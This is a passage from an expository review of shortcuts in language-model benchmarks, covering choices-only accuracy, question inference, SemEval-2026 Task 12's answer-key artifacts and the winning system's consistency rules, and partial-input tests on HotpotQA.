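The method needs questions that make sense on their own and have one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their items for this reason, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. Questions about causes would be especially difficult, because they can have several true answers. If the question is what caused the flood at Marn, "the river broke its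 banks" is true but doesn't match a reference answer about three days of rain. In a multiple-choice item, the options show which cause the question is about.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combine the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each make a list of twenty. Recognising the style of right answers helps a model much less here, because the list has five right answers and the model needs the questions to tell where each belongs.

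On QuALITY, a benchmark of long passages, this lowered accuracy by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eleven models, and by 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest. Eltahir and colleagues call the loss "elimination credit", meaning the credit a model gets in the usual format for ruling out an item's own distractors. Part of the loss comes from fewer lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.4% with four options. If it had known some answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 62.5% with twenty. It scored 46.7%, so guessing explains only about a third of its loss.

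The longer list does not explain the models' trouble either, because they had trouble only when it contained plausible wrong answers. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as on the original items, though the list was just as long.

### Guessing the missing question

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options rather than relied on a superficial cue. If the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a reader might guess that the question asks for a renewable resource and choose trees. That takes knowledge of the subject and some skill in working backwards from evidence.

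Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, proposed that language models do something similar. They gave four open models the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The researchers then tested three explanations:

1. **Memory.** They showed the question with blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline.
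2. **Preferences for particular options.** They asked the models to judge each option on its own. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing them.
3. **Inferring the question.** They asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly. In 43 of the cases where LLaMA 2 succeeded on ARC, its question had an answer among the options, and 42% of those questions matched the original in meaning.

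They concluded that models can sometimes recover the question, but that this cannot explain all of their success.

The 2025 study followed this up by testing twelve models that can reason before they answer on three benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full item, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely improved its accuracy when it saw just the options. Reasoning therefore seems to help models use the question more than it helps them choose an answer without it.

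On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so their ordinary scores on this benchmark could have come largely from the answer options. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering.

One of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces on ARC items into six categories to see how the models chose their answers. Half of the traces led to right answers and half to wrong ones. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93%.

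| Category | What happens in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | The model looks for an option that is true in itself | Living things need energy to survive |
| Eliminating options | It discards options that are false | Spiders do not eat grass |
| Finding patterns | It names what the options have in common | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It guesses what the item asks | The item must be about making results reliable |
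| Shallow cues | It uses a feature unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |
| Inconsistency | The reasoning does not support the answer | It says that no prediction is possible, then picks D |

Balepur and colleagues regard only the shallow cues as a clear shortcut, because the first four categories involve skills that exam questions are meant to measure. Shallow cues were the only category that reliably predicted failure on ARC, where they roughly halved the odds of a right answer. On MMLU, no category predicted success or failure.

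The strongest evidence that models infer the missing question comes from traces in which a model guessed one. Among these traces, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the successful ones and 9% of the unsuccessful ones on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. A guess helped when it was good, but bad guesses misled the model, and traces with a guess were no more likely than others to end in a right answer.

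A model might also choose trees because it is the odd one out, and only then think of a question that trees would answer. That question would probably match the original too. The researchers ran three checks on whether the traces were informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's chosen answer from its trace more than 90% of the time, models usually kept the same answer when they switched to reasoning, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as a duplicate option. These checks do not establish that the written reasoning produced the answer, and the researchers treat the traces as soft evidence.

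Traces can still help find bad items. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The item breaks the rule for examiners that options should be of the same kind. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also demonstrates the reaction well. Gemini then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. The repair worked on this item, but the researchers have not tried it on a whole benchmark.

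Models may also reconstruct a question because they remember it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked twelve models to reconstruct medical exam questions from their options. The best models recovered about a quarter of them, and the weakest recovered 9.3%. This suggests memory, because the details of a clinical case are hard to guess, but distinctive options may give away the topic. When shown the full question and options, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. Yet for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Familiarity may have helped with some items, but it can't account for most of the score.

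### Putting the question back

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it. One way to test this is to keep the options the same and change the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". The sun is the right answer to one question and the rain to the other. A model that uses only the options will make the same choice both times, so it will get exactly one right.

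They built the pairs from six existing sets of science and common-sense questions. Two questions could form a pair if the right answer to each had nearly the same meaning as a distractor for the other. This made both options plausible for both questions without new text that might introduce new cues.

Balepur and Rudinger then ranked twelve open models on the original questions and on the new pairs. A model that owed its high rank to the options should have dropped in the second ranking. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse. Here, only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. The researchers found no sign that any of the models was a "choices-only cheater".

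This is good evidence that shortcuts in the options did not determine the ranking, but weaker evidence about how the models answered individual items. If all twelve relied on the options to a similar extent, they would all lose accuracy on the new pairs and keep their order. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that newer models do make use of the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared multiple-choice accuracy with accuracy on free answers to the same questions. Some advantage for multiple choice is inevitable, because a model can guess when it doesn't know. They therefore defined exploitation as the advantage that remains after an allowance for guessing:

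*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub> × (*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *A*<sub>MC</sub> is multiple-choice accuracy and *A*<sub>FT</sub> is free-text accuracy. The twelve models in the medical study averaged 82.3% with four options and 50.9% without them. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%, so *E* is about 0.19. Guessing therefore explains about 12 points of the 31-point gap. Some of the remaining 19 may come from questions that are too vague without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from their own comparison. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar pattern on news questions. Multiple-choice accuracy exceeded free-response accuracy by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

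Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned before seeing the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view tended to do much better than in free text. Replacing the right answer with "No other option is correct" in some questions reduced this advantage, because a model could no longer assume that one of the listed answers had to be right. Making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce it.

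These results are compatible with those of Balepur and Rudinger. A model may work out that the answer to a calculation is 2.9, find only 3.2 and 5.0 on the list, and go back to look for a mistake. This strategy uses the options but also needs the question, so the paired questions would not penalise it and a choices-only test would not detect it.

### Separating inference from flawed items

*BenchMarker*, the toolkit that also checks writing rules, includes a test meant to distinguish flawed items from those where a model has inferred the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from the options alone and guess the question. A judge model compares each guess with the real question. The toolkit uses a majority vote among the three models and reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question does not match.

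This makes a large difference to some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. On HellaSwag, 31% of items still counted as shortcuts, compared with 34% on GoldenSwag, so the cleaned version again did no better than the original. The share was 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which doesn't support the suspicion that model-written distractors add shortcuts. However, a classifier trained on many items may learn faint patterns that a model looking at one item would miss.

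Balepur and colleagues also checked whether these shortcuts inflate ordinary scores. Ten models given the full items averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. If the models had depended heavily on the shortcuts, they would probably have done better on the items that had them.

The toolkit's rule can misclassify answers in two ways. It counts a choice as a shortcut when the model guesses the wrong question, even if the model chose that option because it recalled that only that one is true. It can also mistake memory for inference, since a model may guess the right question because it remembers the item. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so some of the apparent inference on that benchmark could be memory, which the toolkit reports as a separate flaw.

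A low count also does not mean that an item is free of exploitable cues. Raman and colleagues cite work by Turner and Kurzeja, who reached almost 80% on TruthfulQA with a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules. The tree never saw the questions and couldn't infer them, so the cues are evidently there, even if strong models have better ways to find the answer.

Inferring the question is also harmless only if the item tests general knowledge. A model could easily infer from the original options for the flood at Marn that the question asks what caused a flood, and choose the rain. *BenchMarker* would accept this item because the guessed question matches the real one. But the item is meant to test whether the model can find the cause in a set of documents, and the model has not seen any.

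An item like this needs another partial-input test, with the question and options but no documents. If models still succeed, a right answer to the full item is weak evidence that they read the documents. Success on this test doesn't show that they ignored the documents when they had them. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the evidence in the documents, as in the version of the Marn item with the failed dam gate.

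## A shared task on finding the direct causes of news events

SemEval-2026 Task 12 tests models on many questions like the one about the flood at Marn, but uses real news. It is a shared task, a competition in which organisers publish a dataset, teams build systems for it, and the organisers score all the answers in the same way. Each question gives a news event, a collection of documents and four options, any number of which may be direct causes. Cao and colleagues organised the competition and named it Abductive Event Reasoning.

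Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for something observed, as a doctor does when working back from a rash to measles. Cao and colleagues define it formally. Let *O* be the observed event, *K* background knowledge and *H* the set of candidate explanations. The reasoner looks for the simplest and most direct hypothesis *h* in *H* for which

*K* ∪ {*h*} ⊨ *O*

The symbol ⊨ means that the left side logically implies the right side, so the hypothesis and the background knowledge together must imply that the event happened. In the task, the options are the hypotheses, and the model's own knowledge is *K*.

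The formula alone doesn't pick out causes. If officials evacuated Marn because of a flood, it follows that there was a flood, so a consequence can also satisfy the formula. But three days of rain don't strictly imply a flood, because the river might have stayed within its banks. Identifying the cause therefore depends almost entirely on the words "most direct", which Cao and colleagues meant to exclude background conditions.

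### From news searches to questions

The dataset covers 60 news topics from June 2016 to November 2025, including the Brexit referendum, the explosion in Beirut's port and the killing of George Floyd. Cao and colleagues built the questions in six steps:

1. They collected reports on each topic through an automated news search. They also searched for related keywords that tended to lead to other stories, and added those reports as distractor documents.
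2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extracted events from the reports as single sentences, and people removed the malformed ones.
3. GPT-4.5 merged different descriptions of the same event and arranged the events of each topic in a timeline, which people then checked. This reduced 913 descriptions to 865 events.
4. For each target event, all earlier events on the timeline became candidate causes. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave every candidate a causality score from 0 to 100, and large differences between the three scores flagged uncertain cases.
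5. Three annotators independently labelled the candidates as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. The builders dropped a candidate if all three annotators disagreed, and otherwise followed the majority.
6. They took the right options from the confirmed causes and the wrong options from the rest of the timeline.

The task has 2,831 questions. The average topic has about 20 documents with 28,000 tokens in total, and the longest topic has 91,000 tokens. Teams could train their systems on 1,819 questions and tune them on a development set of 400. These two sets share 36 topics, and the 612 test questions are about the other 24.

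There are three kinds of wrong options: events that happened after the target event, events that share names or keywords with it but did not cause it, and background factors with low causality scores. In the Marn item, these are the evacuation, the flood in Osk and the warming climate. Unlike METER's, the released questions aren't labeled with the kind of each wrong option, so a team can't easily tell which kind misled its system.

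All the options come from one timeline, so the same model wrote the right and wrong ones, and a cause of one event often reappears as a wrong option for another. A classifier that looks for differences in style, like those that did well on HellaSwag, should therefore find little to use. But the repeated sentences make a different shortcut possible, which the winning team found.

### How direct a cause has to be

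Cao and colleagues illustrate the task with an item on the shooting of Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. The target event is that videos of the assassination circulated on social media. The candidate causes are that the gunman used a handmade weapon, that security arrested him, that Abe became deputy chief cabinet secretary in the early 2000s, and that a man fired twice at Abe. Only the last is correct according to the answer key.

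The shooting is clearly the best of the four options, but a strict reader could reject it because the target event was triggered by someone filming the shooting and posting the recording. This wouldn't matter in an ordinary multiple-choice test, where the reader only has to find the best option. Here any number of options can be right, so the reader has to judge each one separately and decide how direct a direct cause must be. If the options had included "None of the others are correct causes", as they do in some of the task's questions, a strict reader could have defended choosing it.

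The annotators also found this boundary difficult. Cao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. The annotators reached 0.51. In his textbook, Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Some of the disagreement may be between "moderate" and "strong", which need not affect the answer key. The builders dropped the cases in which all three annotators disagreed, but some answers marked correct may still have had the support of only two of the three.

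The dataset's public page, *semeval2026 task12 dataset*, displays 100 of the training questions, and some of their answer keys are hard to justify. In the questions on the Capitol riot of January 2021, Trump's call to march on the Capitol is marked as a direct cause of the halt to the certification of the election, but not of the five deaths. For a question about why the Capitol Police chief and two other security officials resigned, the correct answers include the storming of the building, the lockdown and the later securing of the building, but not the option that federal agents cleared it. Securing the building seems no more likely than clearing it to have led anyone to resign.

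### The pilot and the leaderboard

A system scores 1 point for choosing exactly the right set of options, 0.5 for choosing only right options but missing some, and 0 for choosing any wrong option.

Before the competition, Cao and colleagues tested three models on 200 questions. They gave the models either the full documents or a timeline summary, written by Gemini 2.0, that left out much of the irrelevant material.

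| Model | Score with full documents | Score with summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.7 | 60.7 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 2.2 |

They concluded that noisy evidence and long contexts substantially affect the search for direct causes. The result for Qwen supports this, but GPT-4's loss is between three and four questions out of 200 and could be due to chance. The summaries also changed several things at once. They were shorter, had fewer distractors, and put the events in order, which makes it easier to reject an option that happened too late. A later section covers experiments that vary length alone.

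The scores with summaries are more informative than the differences, because the three models still missed 30 to 40% of the available points with most of the noise gone. Unless the summaries left out evidence that the models needed, most of the difficulty lies in the options and the idea of a direct cause rather than in finding the evidence. The website for SemEval's *Abductive Event Reasoning* competition attributes the models' trouble to semantic distraction and to plausible but wrong answers, an explanation that fits the pilot better.

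In the competition, 122 participants made 518 submissions. The final ranking has 19 systems, with scores from 0.95 to 0.30. It includes only teams that described their systems in a paper, so some teams report a lower rank than the one listed there. The table below shows some of these systems.

| Team | Score | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.95 | Filtered documents, large models and consistency rules |
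| d-itlab | 0.91 | Separate checks of each option, combined by a trained classifier |
| HCMUS_RepeatedGames | 0.90 | Search, and extra training of a 32-billion-parameter model |
| KDW | 0.88 | A small model trained to imitate a large one |
| CausalMinds | 0.88 | GPT-4.1-mini trained on the task with the options shuffled |
| uir-cis | 0.80 | A trained 32-billion-parameter model with cautious voting |
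| sutta | 0.76 | An untrained 8-billion-parameter model with search and voting |
| YNU-HPCC | 0.73 | A small classifier trained on the task |
| AI4PC-Howard University | 0.53 | Search and checking of the evidence |

Terao and Tachioka (2026), whose system placed second, took care to avoid wrong options. In *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, they had a language model judge each option by itself in several rounds, each stricter than the last. They also measured each option's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to its words. An unexpected sentence has high surprisal. A classifier then combined these signals into a final answer.

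Cao and colleagues conclude from the results that systems depend most on selecting the right evidence. Many good systems searched the documents before answering, and Zou, Yang and Zeng (2026), in *sutta at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, reached 0.76 this way with Qwen3-8B, a compact model they had not trained on the task. But some weak systems also searched. Ayandosu and Aryal (2026), in *Evidence Guided Abductive Scoring with Option Conditioned Retrieval and Constrained LLM Evaluation*, describe a Howard University system that gathers evidence separately for each option, and the university's team scored 0.53. CausalMinds found that training a model on the task worked better than more elaborate pipelines of prompts and checks. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, trained a compact model on the output of a larger one and matched the CausalMinds score. Because the systems differ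 in their models, training and prompts, the leaderboard can't isolate the effect of any one component.

Development scores can overstate how well a trained system handles new topics. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Sun, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that a small trained classifier scored 0.97 on the development questions and 0.73 on the test. The development questions share their topics and documents with the training questions, while the test topics are new. Large models that were not trained on the task did better on the test than on the development set, so the test was not harder in general. The classifier had probably learned which events go together in the 36 training topics, which did not help with the 24 test topics.

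### How the winning system gained its lead

The winning team came from the National Technical University of Athens. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues describe their three-stage system in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026).

In the first stage, a program filters the documents. It links similar documents, weighting similarity of meaning at 70% and shared words at 30%. It then starts from the documents that best match the question and keeps every document it can reach through the links. On average, this keeps 73% of a topic's documents and discards the rest as likely distractors. In the second stage, a large language model writes a short assessment of each option and then gives its answer. In the third stage, a simple program corrects the answers with eight consistency rules.

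Filtering helped strong models only slightly. On the development set, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.781 to 0.785, Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.804 to 0.806 and GPT-5.2's from 0.810 to 0.818. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 improved from 0.44 to 0.53, but Karafyllis and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions.

The consistency rules made the largest difference. On the test set, they raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in reasoning mode from 0.904 to 0.952, recovering half the points it had been missing. Without the rules, this model would have finished just behind d-itlab. A vote among Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.926 without the rules, which would still have won.

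The rules take advantage of two features of the dataset. First, 22.9% of the training and development questions list the same option more than once. Identical options must be either all right or all wrong, so a model that selects only one copy of a right option loses half a point unnecessarily. Second, the 2,219 training and development questions cover only 376 target events, and some events have 16 questions each. The same candidate causes recur in different combinations, so the answer to one question can determine the answer to another.

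Three of the displayed training questions show how this works. Each asks why Huawei announced a timetable for installing HarmonyOS, its operating system, on its devices:

- In the first, the right answer is "None of the others". This rules out the other three options, which are that development began in 2017, that the system supports several programming languages, and that Huawei had released a television running it.
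- In the second, the right answers are the system's public launch and the decision by Google, Intel and other American companies to suspend business with Huawei, which appears twice. The remaining option, the plan to make the system open source, is therefore wrong.
- The third offers the start of development in 2017, the open-source plan, the programming languages and a US trade blacklist.

The first two answers rule out three of the options in the third question, so the blacklist must be right. A program can work this out without any information about the blacklist.

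The table shows how the rules affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on the development set. The gains are cumulative, in points out of 400, and follow the order in which Karafyllis and colleagues introduced the rules. Two other rules had no effect.

| Rule | Answers changed | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the others" cannot be right together with another option | 6 | 6 |
| Copies of the same option are all right or all wrong | 13 | 5.5 |
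| The verdict on a repeated option also holds in other questions on the event | 20 | 7 |
| If three options are identical, the fourth is wrong in other questions on the event | 1 | 1 |
| Options that "None of the others" rules out are wrong in other questions on the event | 4 | 2 |
| If only one option is left, it is right | 1 | 1 |

The rules never turned a right answer into a wrong one on this set. They need some correct answers to start from, and the model has to find those itself. Most of the rules are logically sound, but the one about three identical options works only if the builders never made all four options right.

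Even so, the gain is not evidence of a model's ability to find causes. Someone who wants to know why a river flooded doesn't have a dozen other questions about the same flood, with overlapping lists of options and at least one right answer in each. The score of 0.904 is a better measure of how well the model judged the causes, because 0.952 also reflects how the builders assembled the questions. Karafyllis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules exploit features specific to this task and would have to change for another benchmark.

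The researchers found these features unintentionally while using GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to a model's mistakes. GEPA optimized only for correct answers, and it produced instructions to treat identical options alike and never to combine "None of the others" with another option. The researchers then turned these instructions into rules.

### What the options give away

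The dataset contains even stronger clues, which the winning team's rules don't use directly. Only 324 of the training and development questions offer "None of the others" as an option, although SemEval's instructions to participants state that every question does. By Karafyllis and colleagues' counts, it is the right answer in all 324.

Similarly, 28 of the 100 questions on the dataset's public page repeat an option, and the repeated option is correct in all 28. The builders apparently filled some of the correct-answer slots by drawing the same cause twice.

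A program could answer 39 of the 100 questions using only these two patterns. It would choose "None of the others" wherever that appears, and otherwise choose every copy of a repeated option. It would get all 11 questions with "None of the others" right, and earn full marks on 14 of the other 28 and half marks on the rest. Its total would be 32 points out of 39, without using the documents or the target event. This is an extreme case of choices-only accuracy, since the program doesn't use even the meaning of the options.

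The repeats also make the task look harder than it is. Cao and colleagues present multiple right answers as a core property of the benchmark, because real events often have more than one direct cause. Of the 100 questions, 48 have more than one right option, but in 14 of these the right options all state the same cause.

These patterns can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.904, because it was not trained on the dataset. CausalMinds and HCMUS_RepeatedGames were, and could have learned to favour repeated options without their teams noticing. CausalMinds shuffled the options, which prevents a model from learning that a particular letter is usually right but does not remove the repeated options. Any effect on the test scores also depends on how common repeats are in the test set. They are probably rarer there than in the development set, since only 18.3% of the test questions have several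 right options, against 47.5% of the development questions.

### Errors that the models share

Karafyllis and colleagues compared 14 models from seven developers on the development set to find out what the models had in common. For 42 of the 400 questions, no model chose exactly the right set of options. In 38 of these, the main problem was that the models chose too few. Across the 42 questions, they selected an average of 1.2 options per question, while the answer key had 2.4. Over the whole development set, models chose too few options in 1,389 cases and too many in 52.

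They sorted the 38 questions into three groups. In 18, the models gave an incomplete chain of causes. For example, in a question on South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024, three correct options belong to one sequence of events, but all 14 models chose the same single option. In another 11, the models chose the most immediate cause over earlier conditions. In the remaining nine, the models chose a dramatic cause over a less striking one.

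Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key. One question asks what caused Taliban fighters to spread across the streets of Kabul in August 2021. Twelve models chose the flight of the Afghan president, but the key gives the start of the American withdrawal in early July. The task asks for the most direct cause, so the models' answer is arguably better than the key's. The models also don't always prefer near causes. In questions on Credit Suisse and Myanmar, at least 12 of the 14 models chose a cause that was more remote than the right one.

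The example of a dramatic cause is also open to dispute. It concerns the Lebanese government's resignation after the Beirut explosion of 2020. All the models chose the option that describes the explosion and its death toll, and missed the one about the destruction of hospitals and medicines. Both options describe the same explosion, so a model that picks only one has not necessarily overlooked anything. Similarly, in five questions on Brexit, the models chose the vote to leave but not the holding of the referendum, which happened on the same day.

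Karafyllis and colleagues suspect that the shared errors come from the models' training, not the prompt, because models from different developers tended to fail on the same questions. Their evidence can't settle this, since all 14 models received the same type of prompt. The version they print instructs models to avoid multi-step causal chains and to select several options only if each would be enough to cause the event by itself. A model that follows these instructions will leave out links in a chain and conditions that made the event possible. The researchers later revised the prompt to have models check whether the event could have happened without the candidate cause, and to accept earlier conditions as causes. Comparing the number of missed options under the two prompts would show how much of the problem came from the instructions.

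Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, found that their 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose too many options rather than too few, because it accepted distractors that fitted its general expectations even when the documents did not support them. They made it more cautious by reducing the randomness of its answers and taking a majority vote over nine attempts, and scored 0.80. Language models therefore do not always err by choosing too few options.

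### When it pays to leave out a right answer

The scoring rule gives systems a reason for such caution. Suppose a system is certain that one option is right and that two are wrong, and believes that the fourth is right with probability *p*. If it includes the fourth option, it scores 1 when the option is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its expected score is *p*. If it leaves the option out, it scores 0.5 when the option is right and 1 when it is wrong:

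0.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*/2

Including the option raises the expected score only if *p* > 1 − *p*/2, which means *p* > 2/3. At an estimated probability of 0.6, the option is more likely right than wrong, but the expected score is 0.6 points for including it and 0.7 for leaving it out.

The threshold rises with more uncertainty. Suppose one of the other two options has an independent 50% chance of being right, and the system leaves it out. The answer may then be incomplete whether or not the system includes the fourth option, so including that option gains less, and the threshold becomes 3/4.

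For a system that takes the rule into account, choosing too few options can therefore be a sensible strategy and is weak evidence of poor causal reasoning. But the penalty doesn't explain why the models in the comparison by Karafyllis and colleagues chose too few options if they received the printed prompt, which doesn't mention it. The more likely cause is the instructions about chains and sufficient causes, or the models' training.

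If two options are copies of each other, a system that selects one should always select the other. The 2/3 threshold doesn't apply, because the answer already scores zero if the first copy is wrong, so adding the second carries no extra risk.

Questions with several right answers remain hard for strong models. On the development set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the exact answer to 88.6% of questions with one right option and 60.5% of those with several. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 91.0% and 52.6%. Karafyllis and colleagues attribute the higher test scores to the test set having fewer questions with several right options, but this explains only part of the increase. If Claude had scored the same on each type of question as it did on the development set, the change in the mix would have raised its overall score from 0.828 to about 0.86. It scored 0.904, so the test questions must also have been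 easier for it in some other way.

### What the models may remember

Neither the organisers nor the winning team report a partial-input test with the documents removed, so it is unknown how much of any score came from reading them.

The concern is serious because these events are among the most widely reported of the past decade. A model trained on thousands of articles about Liz Truss's resignation as British prime minister can explain it without twenty more. Cao and colleagues mark the end of GPT-4's training data, December 2023, on a chart of the topics' dates, but they don't compare scores on topics from before and after it.

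Some questions don't even require memory. One asks why Ontario imposed a 25% tax on its electricity exports to the United States. The options are Trump's tariffs on Canada and three events between 1901 and 1913, two of them about the assassination of President McKinley. In the item on Abe, the description of the target event already mentions an assassination, and only one option describes an attack.

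Cao and colleagues' definition of abduction allows a model to use memory, since the model's own knowledge counts as the background knowledge *K*. But if the model already knows the answer, its score doesn't show how well it resists noise from off-topic documents. Removing about a quarter of the documents may have helped strong models so little either because they were good at ignoring irrelevant text or because they made little use of the documents at all.

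A run without documents would help to distinguish the two. If GPT-5.2 still scored about 0.81 on the development set, the documents would be adding almost nothing. If its score fell sharply, it must have been using them, and its small gain from filtering would be evidence of robustness. The experimenter should first remove the repeated options and the questions with "None of the others", so that those clues don't raise the score. The test answers are now public, so anyone can run this experiment, but models trained from now on may have seen the answers.

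## False chains of evidence in multi-document questions

In the shared task on news events, a model that had learned in training why an event happened could answer without using the documents. Multi-hop questions, which require facts from two or more passages, are meant to test whether a model uses all of its evidence. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a model might need one passage that identifies him as Thom Yorke and another that gives Yorke's date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, the link between the two passages.

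*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 112,779 questions. Crowdworkers saw the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles and were asked to write a question that required both. In the standard setting, a model receives these two gold passages shuffled with eight distractors, which a search program chose because they share words with the question. The crowdworkers never saw the distractors, so they could not check whether the ten passages together offered a quicker way to the answer.

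### Answering with half the evidence

Researchers usually score these tests with F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the right one. If *P* is the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, and *R* is the share of the right answer's words that the model gave, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the right answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and the model writes "World's Best Defender", *P* and *R* are both 2/3, so the wrong answer still gets an F1 of 0.67. Published scores are averages over all questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A stricter measure, exact match, counts only answers identical to the right one.

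In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested HotpotQA with a version of BERT that read each question's ten passages separately, so it could not combine them. The model took its answer from the passage it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67 F1, while the best system on the leaderboard at the time scored just under 70.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one passage that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten passages describes an animal, so the first step is unnecessary.

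People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten passages, and another group scored 82 with one of the gold passages missing. The students could presumably combine two facts when they had to, so success with half the evidence means that the question doesn't test this ability, not that the reader lacks it. Min and colleagues examined 100 questions with a bridge entity and found that only 27 required both steps. Another 35 had distractors too weak to make the first step necessary.

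They then chose distractors likely to mislead their model. Its score fell to 47 F1, but rose again to 60 after training on similar distractors. Since this model cannot combine passages, it must have learned another way to answer from a single one. A drop in score on new distractors can therefore show that an old shortcut has stopped working without showing that the questions now require reasoning.

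Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, generated false passages instead of searching for real ones. One of their example questions asks what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. His father is Peter Schmeichel, who was voted World's Best Goalkeeper. A model could find this answer by looking for "voted" and "1992", without working out who the father was. To block this shortcut, a program copied the passage containing the answer, changed "Goalkeeper" to "Defender", and replaced the names that linked the passage to the question. The false passage did not contradict the right answer because it was about somebody else. Jiang and Bansal found no contradictions in the 50 altered items they checked.

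Each false passage replaced an existing distractor, so the number of passages stayed the same. A standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. When the model got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from a false passage 96% of the time, so the false passages had misdirected it, and general confusion cannot explain the drop. Training on similar items raised the score to 37.7.

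These experiments showed that models could skip a step, but did not measure how much of a model's score depended on it. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a partial-input test that does, with "DiRe" short for disconnected reasoning. A model answers each question twice, once without the first gold passage and once without the second, and the test keeps the answer the model is more confident in. If that answer is right, the model could have reached it without connecting the two passages.

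XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 72 F1 on HotpotQA. Only about 18 of those points required both passages, roughly the same as for a much simpler model. Nearly all of XLNet's advantage over that model came from questions XLNet could also answer with half the evidence.

The DiRe test can also count real reasoning as a shortcut. A model that has memorized who sings for Radiohead can answer without the first passage by combining that fact with one from the second. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is more serious for today's models because they have memorized far more. Like other partial-input tests, DiRe also doesn't show how a model reached its answer when it had both passages.

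### Questions that require every step

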